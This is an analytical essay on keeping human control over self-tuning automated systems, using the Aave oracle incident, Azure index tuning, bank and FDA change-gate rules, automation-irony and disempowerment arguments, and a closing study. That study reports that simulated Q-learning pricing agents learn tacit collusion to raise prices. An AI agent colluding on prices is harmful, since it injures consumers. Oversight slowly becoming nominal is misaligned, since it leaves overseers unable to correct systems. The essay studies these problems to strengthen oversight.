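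Pilots had already flown with adaptive controllers by then. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had one that adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded, because a movement that has little effect in thin air can be violent lower down. On a flight in November 1967, the plane entered a spin at high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controller then began a sustained oscillation that kept the response too strong as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. An electrical disturbance and Adams's disorientation also contributed. In 2010 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky re-examined the flight in simulation and argued that an adaptive controller designed with later stability theory could have kept the aircraft under control, a result that supports adaptive control in general. The control surfaces had physical limits on how far and how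 fast they could move, but those limits did not stop the oscillation.

### Harms outside the list, and pressure to widen it

Luo and colleagues report that facility managers can easily tell whether something is wrong in a given situation, but find it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The managers at their two sites had never had to write such a list. A limit on room temperature, for instance, does not protect a chiller from wear if the controller keeps switching it on and off, so the list needed a separate rule against switching a chiller more than once every two hours. People had applied many such rules without writing them down. The envelope does not protect against harms that nobody thought to list, so the argument for limits has the same difficulty as the argument for objectives.

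The limits can also conflict. At times during the trial, no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and the software produced no action. At other times, Trane's rules led to actions that the limits forbade the learned controller from taking. The researchers and Trane then relaxed the limits, which was sensible because the building had already tolerated those actions safely. But limits can also be relaxed for weaker reasons. Operators see the effect of a tight limit on their energy bill every month, but they don't see the accidents it prevents. Gamble and Gao wrote that they had deliberately kept Google's limits narrow and would widen them as the technology matured, to save more energy. Similarly, Phaidra says its steadier control lets customers safely run warmer water instead of overcooling their sites as a buffer against sudden heat. If that control later fails, the site will have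 less of a buffer.

### Small steps and an old reference point

Under a rate limit of 5% a week, a setting that rises by the full 5% every week grows by a factor of 1.05⁵², or about 12.6, in a year. Someone who checked every thirteen weeks would find it 89% higher each time, although no weekly change had broken the limit. The usual remedy is a second limit, tied to a value that a person has approved. If the setting can never be more than 20% above that value, the rise stops in the fourth week. A person then has to renew the approved value regularly, because a limit based on an old value can become too tight or too loose.

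Aave, a blockchain lending platform, had limits of both kinds when an automatic update went wrong on 10 March 2026. Its users pledge digital assets as collateral for loans. If the collateral falls too far in value relative to the loan, outsiders can repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. One common form of collateral is wstETH, a token whose exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly as it earns interest. Aave caps the rate it will recognise because an attacker who artificially raised it could borrow far more than the collateral was worth. The cap is a rate recorded on a past date plus an allowance for growth since then.

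Software run by Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm, calculated updates to the recorded rate and its date. Aave's contracts, the blockchain programs that run the platform, allowed the recorded rate to rise by no more than 3% every three days. According to the *Post-Mortem* on Aave's governance forum, the recorded rate was about 1.1572, and the software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier. That was a rise of 6.1%, so the contract capped the new rate at 1.1919. The contract had no matching limit on the date, so the software set it to one week earlier as planned.

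The contract now held a rate that was too low and a date that allowed only one week's growth. It calculated a cap of about 1.1939, roughly 2.85% below the real exchange rate, and so undervalued the collateral. Borrowers close to their limits appeared to owe too much, and liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $26 million, from 34 accounts. The platform suffered no bad debt, and Aave arranged to compensate the borrowers from recovered funds and its treasury.

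The update broke none of the contract's limits. The 3% limit worked as intended, but it was applied to only one of two values that had to change together, and this caused the harm. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* reply says that the gap grew so large only because nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year, and that this could not happen with regular updates. LlamaRisk is a separate risk-assessment group that Aave partly funds. Its *Post-Mortem* (2026) response blames the software for proposing values that did not fit a fixed, well-known rule. It adds that this was the software's first update and that a simulation beforehand would have revealed the fault.

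Seven weeks later, LlamaRisk (2026) reported the opposite problem in other Aave caps. For the token sUSDe, the recorded rate was 458 days old and the allowance for growth was 50% a year, far above what the token had earned. The cap had drifted 52% above the real exchange rate, so a successful attacker could have inflated the token's value by about half before the cap took effect.

### How defenders of limits reply

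Many of these failures can be remedied without anyone understanding the tuner. Chaos Labs said it would reject any update that put the cap below the current exchange rate plus a buffer, and would choose a date consistent with whatever rate the contract allowed. But the new check runs in the company's own software, so it is not strictly part of the constraint envelope. The company was also discussing safeguards in the contract. These are harder to design because the cap sometimes has to sit below the reported rate to stop an attack. A rule that forbade this outright would disable the protection.

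A minimum that is only part of a system's specification, and isn't enforced from outside the software, can fail whenever the system does. This had already happened at Aave. LlamaRisk documented that another automatic system, which adjusted interest rates, stayed below its own stated minimum for over 125 hours in February 2026.

Defenders can also point out that outsiders can inspect hard limits even when they can't inspect the tuner. LlamaRisk had no access to Chaos Labs' code, but it could read the contract and work out what would happen if the software made the most extreme update permitted. It argued that this check would have exposed the fault before launch, and proposed doing the same for every automatic system on the platform. The result is easy to calculate for a single setting between two bounds, but the 83 limits in Luo and colleagues' trial interacted, and the researchers discovered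 some of the conflicts only when the controller ran out of permitted actions.

Trane's hand-written rules also broke some of the measurement limits, and no one had proved them safe in every condition. A learned controller inside an envelope may therefore be safer than the older system, even if the envelope has gaps. But Luo and colleagues say their safeguards depended on considerable time spent learning how cooling plants work, much of it in discussion with engineers and facility managers. With the envelope in place, the managers didn't have to understand the neural networks, but they still had to know their buildings well enough to notice when a limit was wrong.

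## The view that control lies in governing each change

Model-risk managers, who check the mathematical models that banks rely on, would have insisted on simulating Aave's update before it took effect. They and many product regulators accept that a system may change its own thresholds, or its whole policy, if every change passes a process that people designed. On this view, people need to be able to compare a new version with the old one and keep the old one if it works better, but they don't need to write a complete objective or list every possible harm.

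### How a change gate works

In a champion-challenger test, a bank compares the version in use, called the champion, with a proposed replacement, called the challenger. Both score the same cases, but only the champion's decisions take effect. Once the outcomes are known, the bank promotes the challenger if it did better on an agreed measure. The bank can also let the challenger decide a random share of real cases, which is riskier but shows how customers respond to its decisions.

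Chance limits what such a test can detect. If a model classifies 95% of cases correctly, its measured accuracy on a sample of 10,000 cases will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, because √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022. A gate that rejected every challenger with a lower measured accuracy than the champion would reject about half of those that were exactly as good, so engineers have a reason to tolerate a small loss. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 points would take 190,000 cases.

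A staged release limits the damage from a challenger that passes the test but fails in use. The new version might handle 1% of payments at first, then 10%, then all of them. The early stages protect customers but produce little evidence. If a processor handles a million payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the 1% stage will include about ten fraudulent payments a day. One day's results could not show whether the new version catches 80% of fraud or 70%, because the two rates differ by only one payment in ten.

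Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a monitored measure, such as the error rate, crosses a set limit. It requires the operator to keep the previous version working, and it does not undo harm the new version has already done to people, such as refusing a customer's payment.

A pre-authorised range lets software make small changes without a person's approval. A bank might let software move a fraud threshold anywhere between 70 and 80, as long as each new value passes the automatic test, but require a manager's signature for any value outside that range. The manager could then approve a threshold of 81, which a constraint envelope with the same range would forbid.

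### Automatic indexing in Azure SQL Database

Microsoft has used a gate of this kind on a large scale. A database index works like the index of a book, letting the software find a row without reading the whole table. But each index uses storage and slows changes to the data, so even experts find it hard to choose a good set. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that recommended indexes for every database on Microsoft's cloud platform and created them automatically for a large fraction of those databases. The paper reports that the service significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

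After creating an index, the service checks whether queries have become slower. According to Microsoft, this check takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run, and the service reverses the change as soon as it detects a slowdown. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, by Wu, Dutt and colleagues, cites earlier Microsoft research as showing that the service reversed around 11% of the indexes it created.

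Roughly one change in nine therefore made some queries slower, although the software had predicted a benefit. A person approving each index based on that prediction would have had little reason to refuse the bad ones, which the service caught by measuring their effects.

Wu and colleagues explain why the predictions fail. The software estimates how long a query would take with an index that does not exist yet. If it underestimates how many rows a step will handle, a slow method of combining tables can look fast. In their tests on 724 queries, the recommended indexes cut total running time by 47% but made 46 queries significantly slower.

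They also let the software add one index at a time, without reversing the steps that went badly. For one real workload, 20 of the 140 steps caused significant slowdowns. Summed over all 140 steps, the queries took 13.3 hours with each step's new index and 8.7 hours without it.

Microsoft's service does not test or reverse changes that administrators make by hand, even when it recommended them. In this respect, the automatic changes are under tighter control than the manual ones.

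Customers' willingness to delegate is separate from the quality of the gate, and Microsoft has both expanded and reduced the tuning it automates by default. In January 2018 it began turning automatic tuning on by default. Under *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020), new servers came with automatic creation and removal of indexes switched off, but kept a narrower function that returns a query to its last good execution plan when a new plan runs slower. Microsoft described the new defaults as designed for "optimal database performance", which does not establish that automatic indexing had failed.

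Databases suit this kind of control unusually well. If a new index slows a query, the problem shows up within hours or days, and deleting the index undoes the change. A bank that changes its fraud model, by contrast, may learn only weeks later that a payment it approved was fraudulent, and restoring the old model does not recover the money.

### What bank regulators expect

A 2011 letter called SR 11-7 was American bank supervisors' main guidance on models until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The agencies say the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

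SR 26-2 covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes without such theories, as well as generative and agentic AI. Oddly, whether the guidance covers a self-tuning system can therefore depend on what sets its thresholds. A fraud threshold written down by a manager would fall outside the guidance. If a statistical tuner took over the threshold, the system could fall inside it, and if a language-model agent then replaced the tuner, the system would fall outside again. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes.

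The American guidance does not specifically address models that recalibrate themselves. It treats recalibration as something a bank considers after a model performs badly, and allows the timing of validation to depend on how often the model changes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

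Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines a dynamic model in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) as one "able to adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs". The PRA expects banks to repeat their development tests after material changes, "including material changes over a period of time in dynamic models". The tests should compare the model's output before and after the change with what actually happened.

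The words "over a period of time" mean that a series of small updates can require a test even if no single update would. But each bank sets its own criteria for what is material. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex decision rules that matter to the business, even if they are not models.

The PRA discussed these principles with 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The slides for the meetings, the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), record that firms generally monitored riskier models more often but had few numerical requirements in their policies. The PRA warned that checks every six months may be too infrequent for a dynamic model, which can quickly exceed the level of risk the bank accepted. It suggested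 tracking the cumulative effect of changes that are each too small to be material, approving fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch.

The slides also report the PRA's finding that common explanation methods, which rank the inputs that influence a model most, can get the order wrong when inputs are correlated, as they usually are. Müller and colleagues suggest using explanation methods to show reviewers what has changed between versions. If the PRA is right, a reviewer could mistake a change in the ranking for a change in the model, or miss a real change.

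### Changes approved in advance

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that medical device manufacturers generally have to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves through retraining could therefore require one application after another.

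Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

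Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on scans. In its plan, the company might propose to retrain the software every three months on images from new scanners, and to release only versions that find at least as many tumours as the current one without raising more false alarms. It would also assess the risk that poor images from one hospital make the software worse elsewhere. The FDA would judge these release conditions before any of the later versions existed. The company could not use the plan to start detecting a different disease, because the plan does not describe that change.

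The EU's AI Act contains a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Under Article 43, a change that the provider specified at the initial assessment is not a "substantial modification" and so does not require a new assessment. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but makes an exception for fraud detection, so neither provision would apply to many of the payment filters described earlier.

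These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Freezing a model or monitoring it

European regulators have proposed a stricter rule for drug manufacturing. Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, which is also part of a planned update to EU manufacturing rules, manufacturers could use only frozen models in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A frozen model's parameters no longer change in response to new data, so models that learn during use would be excluded from these applications.

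People could still replace or adjust a frozen model. They would have to document the change, decide whether the model needed retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest. To be accepted, a model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaced.

The draft also requires manufacturers to record how many times they have used each set of test data. The same precaution makes sense for any gate that runs often, because repeated testing gives bad models more chances to pass by luck. If each of 14 bad candidates has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

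Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen discussed "the update problem" in *Science* in 2019. A regulator can authorise only the version of a system it has examined, or it can authorise a system that will keep learning. They argued that regulators should focus more on continuously monitoring risks and less on planning for future changes to the algorithm. A frozen medical model's performance can still change, because patients, equipment and treatments change.

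Müller and colleagues make the same point about a production line for plastic syringes. Raw materials vary from batch to batch, and the machinery behaves differently in its sixtieth month than in its first. A model trained on the early months cannot fully anticipate later wear. They would let the model keep learning but have it recommend settings only within ranges the manufacturer has already validated. They concede that few companies in the industry use such systems yet.

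The argument for freezing a model is that the version in use is the one that was tested. If a model keeps learning, a test covers only the version that existed that day. Later versions have to be checked by monitoring, which may catch some defects in medicines too late.

European regulators have not settled the matter. After a 2025 consultation suggested support for a more permissive approach, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive models and how manufacturers should validate them. The agency also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

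In practice the two approaches overlap. A manufacturer that freezes its model still has to monitor it to know when to replace it, and one whose model keeps learning needs a fixed version to compare it with.

### Fifty small losses

Without that fixed version, a gate can approve a long decline. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, and the gate accepts any replacement that is no more than 0.2 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. This is a reasonable allowance for chance on 10,000 test cases. If every retrain loses the full 0.2 points, accuracy after fifty retrains is

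95 − 50 × 0.2 = 85%.

The error rate has tripled, from 5% to 15%, but no version has failed a test. This would take about a year with weekly retraining, or about seven weeks with daily retraining. Real losses would be less regular, because some retrains would improve the model. But even an average loss of 0.05 points per update, far too small for the gate to detect, adds up to ten points over 200 days of daily updates.

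As with rate limits, the remedy is a second limit tied to the version people last approved. If no version may fall more than one point below the approved model, five successive updates that each lose 0.2 points pass and the sixth fails. Müller and colleagues similarly recommend that companies review changes across several versions, and the PRA suggests tracking cumulative change.

A model's decisions can change even when its accuracy does not. Two models that are each right in 95% of cases can disagree on up to 10% of them, if they make their mistakes on different cases. A bank that checks only accuracy could therefore approve a new version that treats one customer in ten differently. To notice this, the bank also has to count the decisions that differ from the previously approved version's and look at which customers they affect.

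A frozen reference becomes a problem when the world really has changed. Suppose fraudsters have switched to new methods since the bank approved its model, and a retrained candidate is available. The bank can test both models on the cases it used for the original approval or on recent ones.

| | Accuracy on the original test cases | Accuracy on recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 95% | 80% |
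| Retrained candidate | 88% | 91% |

If the bank tests on the original cases, the candidate is seven points worse and fails, so the bank would keep a model that gets one in five recent cases wrong. If it tests on the recent cases, the candidate passes easily, but the reference has become a weak standard, so later versions could fall from 91% to 79% and still be within one point of it.

The bank can solve this by approving the retrained model as the new reference. But someone has to decide whether 91% accuracy is acceptable, and whether it fell from 95% because fraud has become harder to detect or because the training data have become worse. The test scores alone are not enough to settle this. If software renewed the reference every month without human approval, small losses could again accumulate.

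### Approving daily updates

A bank with 100 models that update every day makes 36,500 changes a year. If a person spent an hour on each, the bank would need about 20 full-time reviewers, and most of the changes they reviewed would be trivial. Evidence on human supervision gives reason to doubt that they would notice the few that mattered.

At a separate series of Bank of England meetings in late 2025, several industry participants said that traditional model validation would become unsustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. Some proposed more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems, and less on understanding how each model works inside. Regulated firms have an interest in lighter validation, but the arithmetic supports their concern about the volume of work.

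When updates come daily, people can realistically approve the test that each new version must pass and let software apply it. They choose the test data, how much loss to tolerate, the reference version and the conditions for rollback. The FDA's plans give this arrangement a legal form. The configurer, who once set a fraud threshold, now sets the thresholds of the test that a new fraud threshold must pass, and those can be wrong in the same ways.

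The gate also has to produce a result before the next update arrives. Microsoft's check of a new index can take 72 hours. If the service changed the same database every day, up to three changes could be under test at once, and a slowdown would be hard to trace to any one of them. If customers take 60 days to dispute a payment, a fraud model that updates daily has changed 60 times before the bank knows how well the first version did. The bank can train the model daily but release a new version only once a month. This gives people time to assess each version, but it also gives fraudsters up to a month to exploit any weakness they find.

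A gate controls very little if the developers can loosen it whenever an update fails. The PRA therefore expects the people who validate a model to be independent of those who build it. The Federal Reserve looks for "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Under SS1/23, the most consequential setting may be the bank's own definition of a material change. If the bank sets that threshold too high, a dynamic model could drift for months before anyone had to approve the result.

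## The view that the remaining human control is nominal

People can keep the authority to revise an objective, move a limit or reject an update long after they lose the ability to use that authority well. Sceptics expect this to happen to many people who configure self-tuning systems. A bank would still have someone formally in charge of its fraud thresholds, but that person would no longer know enough to change one for a good reason. The sceptics' argument draws on works about factory operators, learning machines, government algorithms and whole economies, so applying it to people who configure these systems takes some care.

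### Skills that fade with disuse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators in industrial plants who had once run the equipment by hand and now watched a computer do it. Designers left them two jobs, noticing when the automation was going wrong and taking over when it did.

Both jobs need skills that operators lose under automation. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator becomes a beginner again, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, because they build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had formerly run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

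Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in moving people to a higher level of supervision. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. People can only judge at "some meta-level" whether the decisions are acceptable. She called this an "impossible task", since it is unclear what standard people should use if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

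A plant operator may have minutes to act, whereas a configurer may have days to study a threshold. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But extra time doesn't supply knowledge that a configurer never acquired, so the argument about skills applies better to configurers than the argument about speed does.

### Machines that nobody can predict

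*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) added a moral argument. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that changes its own rules during use can depart from any description the manufacturer wrote.

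One of his examples is a group of lifts that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can answer that the system has changed its own settings since installation. Even a proof that average waiting times will approach the minimum would not settle who is responsible for this failure.

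Matthias argues that the programmer has handed part of the control to the environment, in this case the passengers whose movements the system learns from. A fraud filter's environment includes people trying to mislead it. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution.

The gap may be narrower than Matthias suggests. Nobody can predict every movement of the lifts, but the building's owner could have required the system to send one to anybody who had waited five minutes. It is reasonable to blame an owner who did not set that limit. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. His argument is strongest where people could not have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and so could not have set a limit on it.

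### Supervision that gives cover

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human supervision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents of this kind. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green found that most research gave little reason to think people could provide the supervision these documents called for.

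Green also argues that requiring human oversight does harm because it makes a flawed system look safe. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had doubts about a commercial risk score, but it let judges use it in sentencing because they could depart from it. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, agency leaders and vendors can take credit when an algorithm works and let junior staff take the blame when it fails.

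Green was writing about people who judge single decisions, and he explicitly distinguishes this from broader forms of governance. His remedy resembles a change gate. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show by experiment that staff could supervise it, and win public approval.

A sceptic who extends Green's findings to configurers therefore has to show that their job is similar, and in some ways it is. A firm may adopt a tuner because it picks better thresholds than the staff do, then ask the same staff to approve its choices. The firm can also point to the named owner of the thresholds when a regulator complains, whether or not that person could have prevented the failure. But a configurer can test a threshold on thousands of past cases, which a judge deciding one defendant's case cannot do.

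### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human labour and thought. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to represent them. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would have less reason to do so. People could lose bargaining power as AI replaces them, and institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system seeks power.

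Competition would make handing control to AI hard to resist, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that hands over more. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they also have less reason to learn it, which makes the handover more necessary. On a smaller scale, a bank can ignore its analysts' objections once it no longer needs them to set fraud thresholds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, although people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. Most data-centre operators are reluctant to let AI change equipment configurations, which is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that firms could use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. Their forecast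 concerns whole societies and rests largely on reasoning about incentives, so it is weak evidence about what will happen in any one firm.

### How a bank could lose control of its thresholds

Suppose a bank has 400 fraud thresholds for different countries and kinds of merchant. Each takes three hours to review, so eight analysts working 37.5 hours a week can review them all in four weeks. The bank then introduces a tuner.

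At first the analysts approve every change. They agree with nearly all of them, so the bank lets the tuner manage 380 thresholds alone and leaves the analysts the 20 for its largest merchants. Over time, fewer people know the reasons behind the values of those 380. If 15% of the analysts leave each year, fewer than half of the original team remains after five years, and their successors have never set most of the thresholds.

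The bank has kept a copy of the old values, but it has since replaced the scoring model, and a score of 75 no longer means what it did. There is now no manual system to go back to. The analysts also have little to do, so the bank cuts the team to two.

Reviewing all 400 thresholds by hand would now take 16 weeks. If running on outdated thresholds costs £50,000 a day in extra fraud, switching off the tuner would now cost £5.6 million, up from about £1.4 million with the original team. This assumes that two newcomers work as quickly as experienced analysts. Each decision was reasonable. The manager can still order staff to switch the tuner off, but would need much stronger evidence of a fault to justify the cost.

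That evidence may be hard to see. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. If the bank's fraud model slowly gets worse, the tuner might lower the blocking threshold from 75 to 60 to keep missed fraud steady. The bank's report on fraud losses would show nothing unusual while the system refused more and more honest customers.

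The bank could prevent some of this by having analysts set a different sample of thresholds by hand each month. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators run the process manually for a short part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A manager looking for savings may find that spending hard to defend.

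### Tests of real control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to accept moral responsibility for its effects.

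A fraud filter fails the tracking condition if it keeps refusing tourists' payments after the bank has decided to allow them. It fails the tracing condition if the engineers who understood it have left and the bank's staff never learned how it works. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a system can meet both while running by itself.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control means preventing failures by setting limits in advance or intervening while the system runs. Oversight means governing the system or reviewing what it has done. An auditor who finds a bad threshold in a quarterly review is exercising oversight, and can prevent the next failure only if someone can change the system.

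Both depend on people noticing failures. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision: coverage multiplied by the rates of detection and remediation. Suppose a bank reviews half of its tuner's changes, spots 40% of the bad ones among them and reverses 90% of those in time. It stops 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18% of all bad changes. The bank could truthfully report that it reverses nine in ten of the bad changes it finds, although more than four in five of all bad changes stay in force or do damage before they are reversed.

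Together, these tests suggest four questions to ask about any self-tuning system.

| Question | What would justify a yes | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone know the current rule? | Staff can find out which threshold or policy is in force and what it does | The rule changes before anyone has examined it |
| Can they judge it? | They have evidence that does not come from the tuner, and know what a bad rule would look like | They see only the score that the tuner is maximising |
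| Can they change it in time? | They can notice a fault, decide what to do and act before serious harm occurs | The harm is over before the review begins |
| Can they make the change hold? | The new rule stays in force until a person revises it | The tuner reverses the change, or the firm cannot afford to keep it |

People can have some of these abilities without the others. The group at Google that mistook its own bug for a fault in Autopilot could override its memory limits, but for weeks it could not judge them correctly. After the faulty update at Aave, people worked out what had gone wrong and planned a correction, but liquidators had already taken the collateral.

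A change may also fail to last. If a manager raises a threshold from 70 to 80 to stop refusing tourists but leaves the tuner's objective alone, the tuner may soon return it to 70. To make the change last, the manager would have to revise the objective or set a minimum that the tuner cannot alter.

The answers also depend on whose control is being considered. Stripe's engineers may be able to know, judge and change a threshold that a merchant cannot, in which case human control is real but belongs to Stripe.

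### Arbitrary thresholds and thermostats

One objection is that some configurers had little real control to lose. A bank might leave a fraud threshold unchanged for years and forget why it chose the value. The bank would then be unable to judge the threshold and might take years to notice that it was wrong. Replacing that fixed threshold with one that a tuner updates and staff test every month could increase human control.

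This is a good reply to the claim that delegation always reduces control, but control over a neglected fixed threshold is easy to recover. A new manager can read the number, change it and expect it to stay changed. After years of automatic tuning, the manager may first need a new team and a new set of thresholds. A fair comparison would apply the four questions to both the old and new systems, and would include how hard it is to take control back.

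Another objection is that people have long delegated small decisions to machines without losing anything of value. Nobody wants to switch the heating on and off by hand when a thermostat can do it. Manheim and Homewood cite a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers define its limits in advance, and drivers have no reason to want more control over it.

An ordinary thermostat does well on all four questions. Its rule stays the same, the person who set the temperature can feel whether the room is too cold, and a new setting stays until somebody changes it. A fraud filter is different, because the bank usually never learns whether a payment it refused was honest, and the customer who suffers did not choose the threshold. The sceptics' argument therefore applies best to systems whose mistakes are hard to see, quick to do damage or hard to reverse, and has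 little force where a person can easily notice and undo a bad result.

### What would count against the view

A sceptic could dismiss successful supervision as luck and treat failed supervision as proof that human control is nominal, so almost any result would fit the sceptic's view. To avoid this, a firm and its critics would have to agree in advance on what counts as real control, and then test for it.

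The firm could switch off the tuner for a week, without warning the staff, and measure the losses. If it repeated this every year and the losses stayed stable and acceptable, it would have good evidence that a manual alternative still existed. Engineers could also plant harmful changes in a test copy of the system and record how many the configurers caught and reversed before the simulated harm occurred. If people who had never set thresholds by hand did as well as those who had, Bainbridge's concern about later generations would seem unfounded in that setting.

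Records of real interventions would also help, but counting them is not enough. Configurers who reject 1% of updates may be approving the rest without thought, or their tuner may nearly always be right. A high rejection rate is no better as evidence, since Green found that people often override algorithms for the worse. The useful figure is how often a rejected update would have done more harm than the rule people kept. The firm can estimate this by running both on later cases with known outcomes.

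## Pricing algorithms and whether a stated objective fixes what they do

Once a bank has estimated the chance that a payment is fraudulent, the costs of its two kinds of mistake determine a single best threshold. Pricing is harder because a shop's best price depends on how its rivals will respond. Two shops told only to maximise profit might undercut each other until little profit is left, or they might both keep prices high because each expects a cut to start a price war. Either pattern can be each shop's best response to the other. If pricing software can learn either one, the person who told it to maximise profit has not decided which it will follow.

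Economists call the second pattern tacit collusion if the firms never agreed to it. Prices stay above the competitive level because a firm that cut its own price would lose more from its rivals' response than it gained from the cut.

### How a Q-learning seller works

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two competing sellers use Q-learning to set prices. In each period, both sellers choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the price a monopolist would charge.

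The state is what a seller knows when it chooses, here the two prices charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 15 possible prices in each, so the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell estimates the total future profit from charging a given price in a given state. After each period, the seller updates only the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next state).

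The learning rate α determines how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor δ determines how much future profit counts, so with δ = 0.95 a profit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.95 today. Suppose α is 0.15 and the cell for a price in the current state holds the value 5. The seller charges that price, earns 0.34, and reaches a state whose best cell is worth 6. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.16. The increase comes mostly from the value of the next state, not the profit just earned.

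A seller has to experiment, because always picking the price with the highest value would teach it little about the others. In period t it chooses a price at random with probability e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. With β = 0.000004, which Calvano and colleagues used for their closest analysis, a seller still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million.

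The researchers chose the grid, the length of memory and the values of α, β and δ. They did not write a pricing rule or tell the sellers to collude. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

### What the sellers learned

Each unit cost a seller 1 to supply. In ordinary competition, each seller would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. If they acted together as a monopolist, each would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338. Calvano and colleagues placed the sellers' actual profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive profit, to 100%, the profit under full collusion.

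Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the average result ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per period. The result fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

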